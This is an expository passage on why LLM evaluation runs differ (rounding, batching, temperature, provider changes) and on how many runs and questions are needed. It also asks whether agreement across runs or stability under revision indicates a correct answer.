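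Differences between runs can also be mistaken for an effect of revision. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) describes a test of AI code review on 24 cases with planted defects. A version with two rounds of review found 22 defects and a version with one round found 14, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). But the two-round version had already found 20 in its first round, using the same prompt as the one-round version. Only two of the eight extra defects came from the second round, and the other six came from the difference between the two runs. Comparing the second round with the first within each run avoids this mistake.

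## Why repeated runs differ and how many are needed

In the code review test, two runs of the same first prompt found 20 and 14 defects. These differences can come from the model's random choice of words, rounding in the server's arithmetic, changes by the provider, or the tools and judges used with the model. An evaluator can remove some of these causes but has to average out the rest over repeated runs.

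### How a rounding error changes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favors high scores:

probability of a token ∝ e^(score / T)

When the software chooses between only two tokens whose scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 97% of the time at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score, which removes this source of randomness.

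The scores themselves can still vary because computers round, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models commonly run in a number format called BF16, which keeps between two and three significant digits, and each score depends on a huge number of additions.

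The order of those additions depends partly on other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and it divides up the sums differently for small and large batches to keep its processors busy. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason the same request gets different answers. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics chip and got identical results, which is evidence against the common earlier explanation that parallel processors finish in a random order. A server that received exactly the same batches would also produce identical results, but users can't control who else is sending requests.

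Usually one token is far more probable than the others, and a rounding error makes no difference. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a small DeepSeek reasoning model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so at temperature zero the two runs produced different words. A model chooses each word based on all the text before it, so the runs could differ more and more from then on.

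Every revision adds text and therefore more near ties. Suppose each response has a 20% chance of differing from the matching response in another run. Over rounds 0 to 3, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of pairs of runs would have identical transcripts. Once two runs differ, the difference can carry into the next prompt. If the prompt includes the model's full responses, two runs that reached $80 by different reasoning get different prompts, and their revisions may differ as a result. They get the same prompt if it includes only the last final answer.

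### Temperature zero in practice

Test scores can vary widely between runs even when the settings are meant to make outputs repeatable. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. On some tasks, the best and worst runs were 5 to 15 percentage points apart. GPT-4o answered 88% of the college mathematics questions correctly in at least one run, but only 44% in all ten.

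Some of that gap may come from the answer-extraction software, which relied on many fixed rules. The text itself also varied. GPT-4o didn't give ten identical responses to any of the 100 mathematics questions. Longer outputs were less stable, as one would expect if each token is another chance to diverge. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its output was identical every time. They suspected that batching caused the variation, but they couldn't inspect the commercial servers.

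Thinking Machines Lab tested that explanation. At temperature zero, it asked a large open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Over the full 1,000 tokens, the most common version appeared only 78 times. The lab then replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

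Hardware also affects results. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on two types of graphics chip, with two or four chips and three batch sizes. In BF16, more than 90% of the small DeepSeek model's responses to a set of mathematics problems diverged across these twelve setups. In FP32, a format that keeps about seven digits, only 2.2% did. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 across the setups was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

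Answers from more recent models still vary between runs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models four versions of 60 graduate economics problems, five times each at temperature zero. Within each set of five runs, the answer changed between consecutive runs an average of about 0.6 to 0.7 times. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models tended to switch between answers. Rounding may not explain all of this variation, because the requests went through a gateway to outside providers, and different providers may run the same model on different hardware.

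Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. GPT-5 models returned an error when developers tried, according to *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Silently ignoring the setting is more harmful than returning an error, because runs that used the default are then recorded as "temperature 0". *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) reports using temperature zero "for deterministic decoding" with models including GPT-5.1 and a Grok reasoning model. Readers can't tell from this whether each model applied the setting, and the output could have varied even if it did.

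### The cost of identical output

Arithmetic that gives the same results at any batch size is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, open-source software for running language models, soon added the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. Fifty trials of one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs without the fix and always one with it.

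Evaluators can therefore get identical output from an open-weight model on their own server, but at its release the SGLang option did not support models spread over more than two chips or the mixture-of-experts design common among large models. FP32 is an alternative, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial hosted services do not guarantee identical output, and quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

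### Changes by the provider, tools and judges

Providers can change how they handle conversations, which matters especially for tests with several rounds. According to OpenAI's developer changelog, GPT-6.2 changes how the interface keeps a model's earlier reasoning when a developer edits the start of a conversation. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a stricter rule for Claude Fable 5.2, under which a request fails if a program edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn. If an evaluator trims old drafts between rounds, the same code could therefore run a different test on a new model, or fail.

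Naming a dated version of the model protects against silent updates, but only until the provider shuts that version down. OpenAI's model list, for example, gives April 1, 2027 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.1-2025-11-13. Evaluators who run their own models avoid this problem, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that graphics chips, drivers and software libraries, among other things, can still change their results.

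Tools also add variation. Web searches are the obvious case, but even a program that checks code can be inconsistent. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) submitted models' programs to the judging system of LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The system rejected 7.3% of them for running too long, but that result can change when identical code is resubmitted.

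Model judges can also disagree about an unchanged answer. In Akimitsu's experiment, a second judge model agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample of 2,750 responses, so about one grade in 40 depended on the choice of judge. An evaluator can measure this variation by grading the same saved answers several times. Replaying saved search results helps separate out the variation caused by the search tool, because any differences that remain must come from elsewhere.

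### Identical transcripts and repeatable conclusions

SGLang's option also accepts a random seed for each request, so the same input and seed produce the same text even at a temperature above zero. This helps developers find faults, because they can replay the exact run in which a revision went wrong.

A single fixed seed is a poor way to measure reproducibility, though. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering the question about the shop correctly with $80 and a 40% chance of answering $84. With one seed, a thousand runs might all return $84. Run agreement would be 100% and accuracy would be zero, even though most users, whose requests have other seeds, would get the right answer. If an evaluator instead gives each run its own seed and records it, anyone can replay a particular run, and the set of runs still shows the variation that users will see.

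A conclusion such as "three revisions raise accuracy by about two points" is repeatable if another team gets a similar estimate with new seeds and similar questions, even if the transcripts differ. Two teams can also produce identical transcripts and make the same mistake, for example by using an extraction rule that misreads the answers.

### How many questions and how many runs

An accuracy score is uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions and because the model may answer the same question differently next time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two parts. Let B be the variance between questions, which reflects how much they differ in difficulty for the model, and W the average variance within a question. With n questions and K runs of each:

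standard error = √((B + W / K) / n)

Two runs of a pilot test are enough for a rough estimate of both parts of the variance, W and B. Suppose accuracy is 70% and the two runs get different grades on 16% of the questions. The total variance of a single grade is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. W is half the share of questions with different grades, or 0.08, so B is 0.21 − 0.08 = 0.13. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

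| Questions | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error for similar new questions | Standard error for these same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 200 | Unlimited | – | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. For predicting how the model will do on similar questions, running each question five times narrows the interval only from about ±6.4 to ±5.3 points. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 1,000 questions would narrow it to ±2.8. The last column is for someone who cares only about these particular questions, such as a company with a fixed list of 200 tasks. The choice of questions then adds no uncertainty, so repeated runs narrow the interval as much as new questions would.

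Zhou and colleagues measured how much repeated runs help. They gave 16 models 99 recent LeetCode problems five times each, with two prompts. About 80% of the problems passed in all five runs or failed in all five, so there was little within-question variation to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, and the narrowing would probably be greater at a higher temperature.

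*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result for MMLU. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores, and the best use of a fixed budget was to add questions first and then different prompt wordings.

New questions aren't free, however, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for the money:

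best K = √((W / B) × (cost of a new question / cost of a run))

In the example, if a new question costs as much as 25 runs, the best number of runs per question is about four. A run with three revisions requires at least four calls to the model, so runs cost more relative to questions and the best number is lower.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W, unless the lower temperature is the one of interest. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a yes-or-no test and a 40% chance in the other half. W is then 0.24 and B is 0.01. At temperature zero, the model picks its more likely answer every time, so it always gets the first half right and the second half wrong. W falls to zero, but B rises to 0.25. The total is still 0.25, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

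### When the result is a change in accuracy

Repeated runs help more when the evaluator wants to measure the effect of revision, because comparing each question with itself removes the differences in difficulty that make up most of B. The re-generation control is the extreme case, because the expected change on every question is zero and all the variation is chance. With W at 0.08 for each answer, the difference between two independent answers has a variance of 0.16. Over 200 questions, the standard error of the change is 2.8 points with one run and 1.3 with five, the same as 1,000 questions with one run would give. Repetition will help somewhat less for revised answers, because the effect of revision varies between questions.

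The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% level is:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the change per question) / (change to detect)²

An evaluator would need about 1,400 questions with one run each, or 280 with five runs each, to detect a three-point change in the control. Miller applies the formula to a comparison of two models, calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. Its stated correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores implies 1/12, which lowers the number of questions to 727. A thousand is still a reasonable target, especially because the example assumes no variation within questions.

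### Why measuring agreement takes more runs

One run gives an estimate of accuracy, but measuring agreement between runs takes at least two, which give an average over the benchmark. In the pilot, the grades from two runs matched on 84% of the 200 questions, with a standard error of 2.6 points. That may be precise enough for a general description of the model.

Two runs can't show which questions are unreliable, and five are often too few. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, it will be right in all five runs about a third of the time, and its answer will look perfectly reproducible. Estimating that 80% with a standard error of ten percentage points takes 16 runs, and reducing the error to five points takes 64. Rare failures are even easier to miss, since a wrong answer that appears in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of not appearing in five runs and a 36% chance of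 not appearing in 20. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs.

Few evaluators can run every question 59 times, with several rounds in each run. A practical compromise is to run all the questions twice and a random subset of perhaps 40 questions 20 times or more. The subset has to be random because choosing questions that looked unstable in the pilot would exaggerate the variation. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) develops a more formal method for dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. The method narrows the confidence interval when the repeats show little disagreement.

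### Resampling whole questions

Accuracy has a simple standard error formula, but formulas for long-run accuracy and for the change in agreement from round 0 to round 3 are less simple. A *bootstrap* can give a confidence interval for all three. From a test with 200 questions, the software draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the result from this set, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

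Each time the software draws a question, it has to take all of that question's rounds and runs together. Five runs with four rounds each give 20 answers to a question, but these answers are not independent, because the runs share the question's difficulty and each revision starts from the answer before it. Drawing answers separately would also separate a right answer from the revision that made it wrong.

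Treating the answers as independent gives misleading error bars. For the 200 questions with five runs each, it would give a standard error of 1.4 points at any one round. The correct standard error is 2.7 points when generalizing to new questions and 0.9 points when rerunning the same ones. Zhou and colleagues found error bars that were off by about a factor of two, some too wide and some too narrow. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking of 16 models were too close to separate.

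Zhou and colleagues also resample the runs within each question they select. This is reasonable for accuracy, but it inflates measures of agreement because a run drawn twice always agrees with itself. It is better to keep each question's original runs when measuring agreement.

Some benchmarks need larger groups. In DROP, a reading test, many questions refer to the same passage, so the bootstrap should draw whole passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Intervals also become unreliable with few groups. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 as a common minimum, and by that standard AIME's 30 problems are too few for reliable intervals.

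### What to report

Incomplete reporting is a practical obstacle to repeating such tests. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, describe an attempt to rerun 18 published studies that used OpenAI models and had shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. A report on repeated revision should summarize the records kept for each answer, such as the model version, dates, prompts and graders. It should also state:

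- the settings that the model actually applied, including reasoning effort, and whether its hidden reasoning carried over between rounds
- the number of questions, runs and rounds, the rule for stopping and the seeds, if any
- any tools that the model used, with their versions
- what stayed the same between runs and what changed, such as the day, the provider or the hardware
- the uncertainty of each result, what the bootstrap resampled and whether the interval applies to new questions or only to these

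A result might then read: "Over 200 questions with five runs each, three revisions changed accuracy by +2.1 points (95% interval for similar questions −0.4 to +4.6, resampling whole questions)." Baltes and colleagues also recommend publishing the logs and including an open model as a baseline. The logs let others regrade the answers after a provider withdraws the model, and anyone with a copy of the open model can rerun the whole procedure.

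## Whether agreement and stability indicate a correct answer

An evaluator with an answer key can measure correctness directly. A user without one may trust an answer because five runs all gave $80, or because it stayed the same through three revisions. How far that trust is justified depends on why the answers agree.

### Why agreement should count as evidence

The case for trusting agreement is that most questions have one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, and that the runs are independent. Two runs both give the right answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and they match on a wrong answer with probability 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06. Two matching answers are therefore right 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.06) = 73% of the time. Three matching answers are right 91% of the time, and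 five 99.4%.

This works even though the model is wrong more often than it is right, because the right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong one. Majority voting relies on the same idea. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes the premise of majority voting as several routes leading to one correct answer while errors lead to different answers.

### How a misconception survives every run

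Now suppose the model tends to subtract one percentage from the other in the question about the shop, so that it gives the wrong answer, $84, in 70% of runs and the right answer, $80, in 30%. The runs are still independent, but the wrong ones now all give the same answer, so adding runs makes the vote more likely to be wrong. A vote of three runs is right 22% of the time, a vote of five 16% and a vote of 25 less than 2%.

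An evaluator without an answer key can't tell which questions are like this. Suppose a model gives the right answer 95% of the time on 85 of 100 questions, and gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time on the other 15. A single answer is right 81.5% of the time. If two runs match, their answer is right about 85% of the time, and the same is true if a hundred runs match, because a misconception is just as likely as knowledge to produce a hundred matching answers. Extra runs can filter out occasional errors, but they can't identify the 15 questions on which the model is *confidently wrong*, meaning it gives the same wrong answer in nearly all runs.

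*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives an exact condition for trusting agreement. If the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1/L of a model's wrong answers to a question, then the model's most common answer must be correct whenever its probability is above 1/L. This threshold is about 17% when errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers (L = 6), but no level of agreement is enough when a single misconception produces every error (L = 1).

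For questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median estimate of L ranged from 1.33 to 1.50 across models. For half of those questions, a safe threshold would therefore have been at least 67% to 75%, depending on the model. The condition explains when agreement indicates a correct answer, but nobody can apply it to a new question because calculating L requires knowing which answers are wrong.

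*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a strict version of the confidently wrong answer, in which 15 random samples and the model's temperature-zero answer all have the same wrong meaning. Error detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right answer. Guessing scores 0.5, and semantic entropy scored 0.88 on other errors but 0.46 on errors of this kind. The definition nearly guarantees the low score, because semantic entropy relies on samples disagreeing in meaning and the definition selects errors where they don't.

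### How far wrong answers scatter

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. The experiment used Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so the two modes could be compared using the same weights. The table gives the probability of a match for the 32-billion-parameter version.

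| Benchmark | Form of the answer | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Whole number up to 999 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Wrong answers tend to differ from one another on AIME, but on the multiple-choice tests they mostly match. Wrong options picked at random would match far less often, one time in three with four options and one in nine with ten. Two matching answers are therefore much stronger evidence of correctness on an AIME problem than on a multiple-choice question.

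Wrong answers from repeated runs matched each other more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons of benchmark and model size. This could be partly because a reasoning model fails only on harder problems, but the result held in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model is therefore wrong less often, but when it is wrong, another run is more likely to repeat the mistake.

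### Ding's 265,000 answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement indicates a correct answer, using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people were assigned questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME and asked each one 50 times at temperature 1. Some compared the small models nano and mini, some compared mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, and some compared mini with the full GPT-4.1. For each set of 50 answers, Ding recorded the run agreement and whether the most common answer was right.

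Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but not strongly. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and the maximum is about 0.87 because each answer is either right or wrong. They were generally higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), as one would expect if wrong answers vary more when they are numbers than when they are multiple-choice options.

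The next table shows what high agreement was worth on GPQA.

| Model | Wrong, all sets | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers were the most consistent across runs but no more accurate than mini's. When at least 80% of its runs agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%), only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%. These figures imply an error rate of about 65% when agreement was lower, so agreement did carry some information about correctness. But GPT-4.1 reached the 80% threshold so often that reaching it was only weak evidence of a correct answer.

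Many of GPT-4.1's errors recurred when different people tested it. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every tester found it confidently wrong, which Ding defined as at least 80% agreement with at most 30% of the answers right. Each question had only 2.5 testers on average, so "every tester" often means two or three people.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stopped once the answers reached a consensus. It needed an average of 19.8 answers instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and its majority answer was wrong exactly as often as with all 50. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, it needed 82% fewer answers. This fits the argument about misconceptions, because if a model keeps giving the same answer, more runs won't change the majority, whether that answer is right or wrong.

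The data have some weaknesses. Nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates, and the participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Ding repeated part of the test with known versions on 48 questions and again found more agreement from GPT-4.1 than from mini (0.89 against 0.82), though both were 48% accurate. The main study covers only two benchmarks and no reasoning models. Some of the answer keys also look wrong, which would make some correct answers look confidently wrong.

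The 48% figure therefore describes one model on questions that were very hard for it. The results were quite different on an easier test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 77 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. It was right on 75 and gave the same answer every time on 75, so at least 73 of its 75 unanimous answers, or 97%, were right. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the models tested made few errors, but here too, when they missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times.

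### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice test, runs can also agree because the model favors options in a particular position. Ding tested this by putting the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and asking each version 50 times. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on 56% of the questions, compared with 35% for mini. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, although D should have been correct 25% of the time.

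Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but avoiding D can't be the only reason. Ding had picked twelve questions for each correct letter, so avoiding D should have led to about as many wrong answers before the shuffle as after it. Chance may have contributed, since the confidence intervals overlap.

Shuffling the options between runs is an easy improvement because it makes position bias show up as disagreement, but it won't expose a misconception about the content. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports on twelve models that answered 1,700 questions with the options in eight different orders. The models gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12.1% to 27.0% of the questions, depending on the model.

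### Errors that different models share

Ding gave 48 GPQA questions to three Claude models, ten times each. The largest, Opus 4.7, agreed with itself most. On 88% of the questions, at least eight of its ten answers matched, but 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. This resembles the GPT-4.1 result, but the test was small. Opus was right on 58% of the questions and Sonnet on 63%, a difference of two questions. Ding also could not control the temperature.

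GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong. Their general letter preferences would predict about five. GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 matched on ten of 15. GPT-4.1 and Opus matched on six of 12, which chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.07).

Models also share errors in larger comparisons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), with data on up to 349 models, found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. The most accurate model available to check an answer may therefore be among the least independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions,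 compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

When several models unanimously contradict the answer key, the key may be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used this to look for errors in a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, all the readable answers from three models agreed on an option that the key marked wrong. These questions are worth checking by hand, but unanimity doesn't prove the key wrong, because these models often made the same mistake. Pairs of them chose the same option in 64% to 74% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 26% to 27% expected by chance.

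For some tasks, human judgment is the only answer key. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' difficulties in tutoring conversations and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human reference. The two human raters had scored only about 0.59 with each other before they discussed their differences. The models thus agreed with the reference about as well as the raters had initially agreed with each other, but they agreed much more among themselves.

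### Consistent agents and hard questions

Consistency is a better sign of a correct answer in agents, at least on average. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, with tools for searching and reading the source passages. A model counted as consistent on a question if its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on consistent questions and 41% to 65% on inconsistent ones.

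The result for the 36 hardest questions appears to be the opposite. The four models were consistent in 61 cases (one case is one model on one question), and Mehta's grading software marked 52 of them (85%) wrong.

Task difficulty explains much of both results. On an easy question, the obvious search leads to the right passage, so most runs take the same steps and succeed. Mehta's counts show how much the mix of easy and hard questions differs between the two groups.

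| Questions | Consistent cases | Inconsistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 132 easy | 371 | 98 |
| 32 medium | 47 | 64 |
| 36 hard | 61 | 69 |

Easy questions make up 77% of the consistent cases but only 42% of the inconsistent ones, so the overall comparison partly compares easy questions with hard ones. Among easy questions alone, the advantage of consistency is between −0.5 and 16.5 percentage points, down from between 18 and 45 points overall.

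Hard questions are those that the models got right less than 40% of the time on average, so most cases in that group are wrong by definition, whether or not the model was consistent. It is better to compare consistent and inconsistent cases on the same hard questions. The differences in accuracy were small and mixed, with consistent cases 4 to 6 points less accurate for three models and 9 points more accurate for GPT-5.

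The grading also made the 85% too high. Mehta attributes about 30% of the 52 failures to wording, such as an answer of "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors in 61 cases, or roughly 60%. The 30% is approximate because a single annotator judged which failures were real. Under a more lenient score based on shared words, consistent cases did 9 to 16 points better for all four models.

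Mehta's main measure compares routes, which doesn't always give the same result as comparing answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent routes, 86.5% against 41.2%. But when Mehta kept only the questions on which three runs gave the same answer, Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. The same filter raised the other models' accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

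### Repeatable lists of the wrong genes

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics comparing gene activity in lung tumors and lymph nodes. Each model performed each task ten times at temperature zero. One task was to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each model's list was identical in all ten runs, but only Gemini's matched the reference list. GPT-5.2's list shared five genes with it, and Claude's shared none.

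The reference list is open to question, though, because it ranks the genes by statistical significance (the adjusted p-value) alone, while Riasat's prompt asked the models to weigh effect size as well. GPT-5.2 may have scored badly because it followed the prompt.

Another task has an unambiguous answer. The models had to list every gene with an adjusted p-value above 0.05 and up to 0.10, and there were 35. The score was the number of genes in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0. A model that returned all 127 borderline genes would get the same score as Gemini, since 35 / 127 = 0.28. This is a real failure to apply a simple filter, and repeating the task would not have revealed it.

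Claude's results are bad enough to suggest that it may not have received the table intact. In a third task, none of the 20 gene names it returned in each run were in the table. Poor reasoning could also explain this, but the published results don't rule out a problem with the input. Near-perfect repeatability is unsurprising at temperature zero. The experiment used only one table, so it shows that a model can be perfectly repeatable and wrong, but not how often this happens.

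### Agreement and unfaithful explanations

In the clinical experiment in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), six models answered 150 medical examination questions ten times each. The scores measure whether an explanation names the facts that the answer depended on. Higher agreement between runs went with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.47), but this doesn't show that agreement is a sign of a wrong answer, because the scores don't measure correctness.

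To calculate this *faithfulness*, Bolla and colleagues had a model list five clinical concepts behind its answer, then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. They counted a concept as a real cause if removing it changed the answer. Only 23.3% of the concepts qualified. Accuracy, by contrast, was highest (87%) in the model with the highest run agreement, MedGemma (0.96), and lowest (55%) in the model with the lowest agreement, OpenBioLLM (0.73).

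Even the result for explanations may be partly an artifact, because the experiment has no control for answers that change by chance. If a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30%, two runs on the same unaltered question will disagree 42% of the time. With a 95% to 5% split, they will disagree less than 10% of the time. If the second request was subject to the same randomness, a model with unstable answers would seem to have faithful explanations even if every concept it named was irrelevant. Asking the unaltered question again would show how often answers change by chance.

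Removing one concept at a time has another problem. If a patient has four signs of the same disease, removing one shouldn't change the diagnosis, so a model that relied on all four would score zero.

### Does surviving a revision add anything?

A model that answers $84 in every run because it subtracts the percentages will probably subtract them again when it checks its work. Stability across revisions and agreement across runs may therefore reflect the same bias, in which case counting both would count the same evidence twice.

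Stability by itself carries some information about whether an answer is correct. On a yes-or-no test, an answer that stays right or stays wrong must be unchanged, apart from a few unreadable outputs. Zhang's counts for BoolQ therefore show how often the first answer was right when the model kept it and when the model changed it.

| Model | First answer right, all questions | When the model kept it | When the model changed it |
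|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.3% | 92.4% | 56.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 85.8% | 88.3% | 29.4% |

A changed answer is a clear sign that the model may be wrong, and a kept answer is slightly more likely than average to be right. But Zhang's models answered each question only once before revising. If a model is evenly split between yes and no, its answer will often change on revision and will also differ between runs. Comparing five separate runs might therefore have identified the same doubtful answers.

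Comparing questions with equal agreement across runs shows whether stability under revision says anything more about correctness. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all five runs on 200 questions, 160 of them correctly, and then revises each answer without new information. If it keeps 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, 80% of the kept answers are right, the same as before, so stability adds no information about correctness. If it keeps 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, 152 of the 176 kept answers are right, or 86%, while only 8 of the 24 answers it changed had been right. The evaluator then repeats the comparison for questions with four matching runs and for each lower level of agreement.

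A *stratified AUROC* reduces this to one number, the probability that a right answer is more stable than a wrong one, counting ties as half and comparing only questions with the same run agreement. A value of 0.5 means stability adds nothing, and the second case above gives 0.675. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) applies this method to other signals. On one set of audio questions, holding agreement constant raised the AUROC of two measures of answer spread from 0.69 to about 0.75.

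The test also needs a control in which the model answers again from scratch, because a revision might expose some unreliable answers just by being another attempt. Stability adds information of its own only if a revision separates right answers from wrong ones better than a sixth independent run does.

No published study seems to have run this test with unaided revision. The closest is *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. Of these unanimous answers, 13.4% were wrong on one benchmark, 17.7% on another and 22.3% on a third. Telling the model to argue against the consensus changed none of 746 answers, so surviving that challenge did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

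Documents with evidence against the answer worked better. They changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. On the benchmark where 86.6% of unanimous answers were right, the most favorable of these rates would still raise accuracy only to 89.5% among the answers that did not change. The documents also supplied new information, so this was not intrinsic revision.

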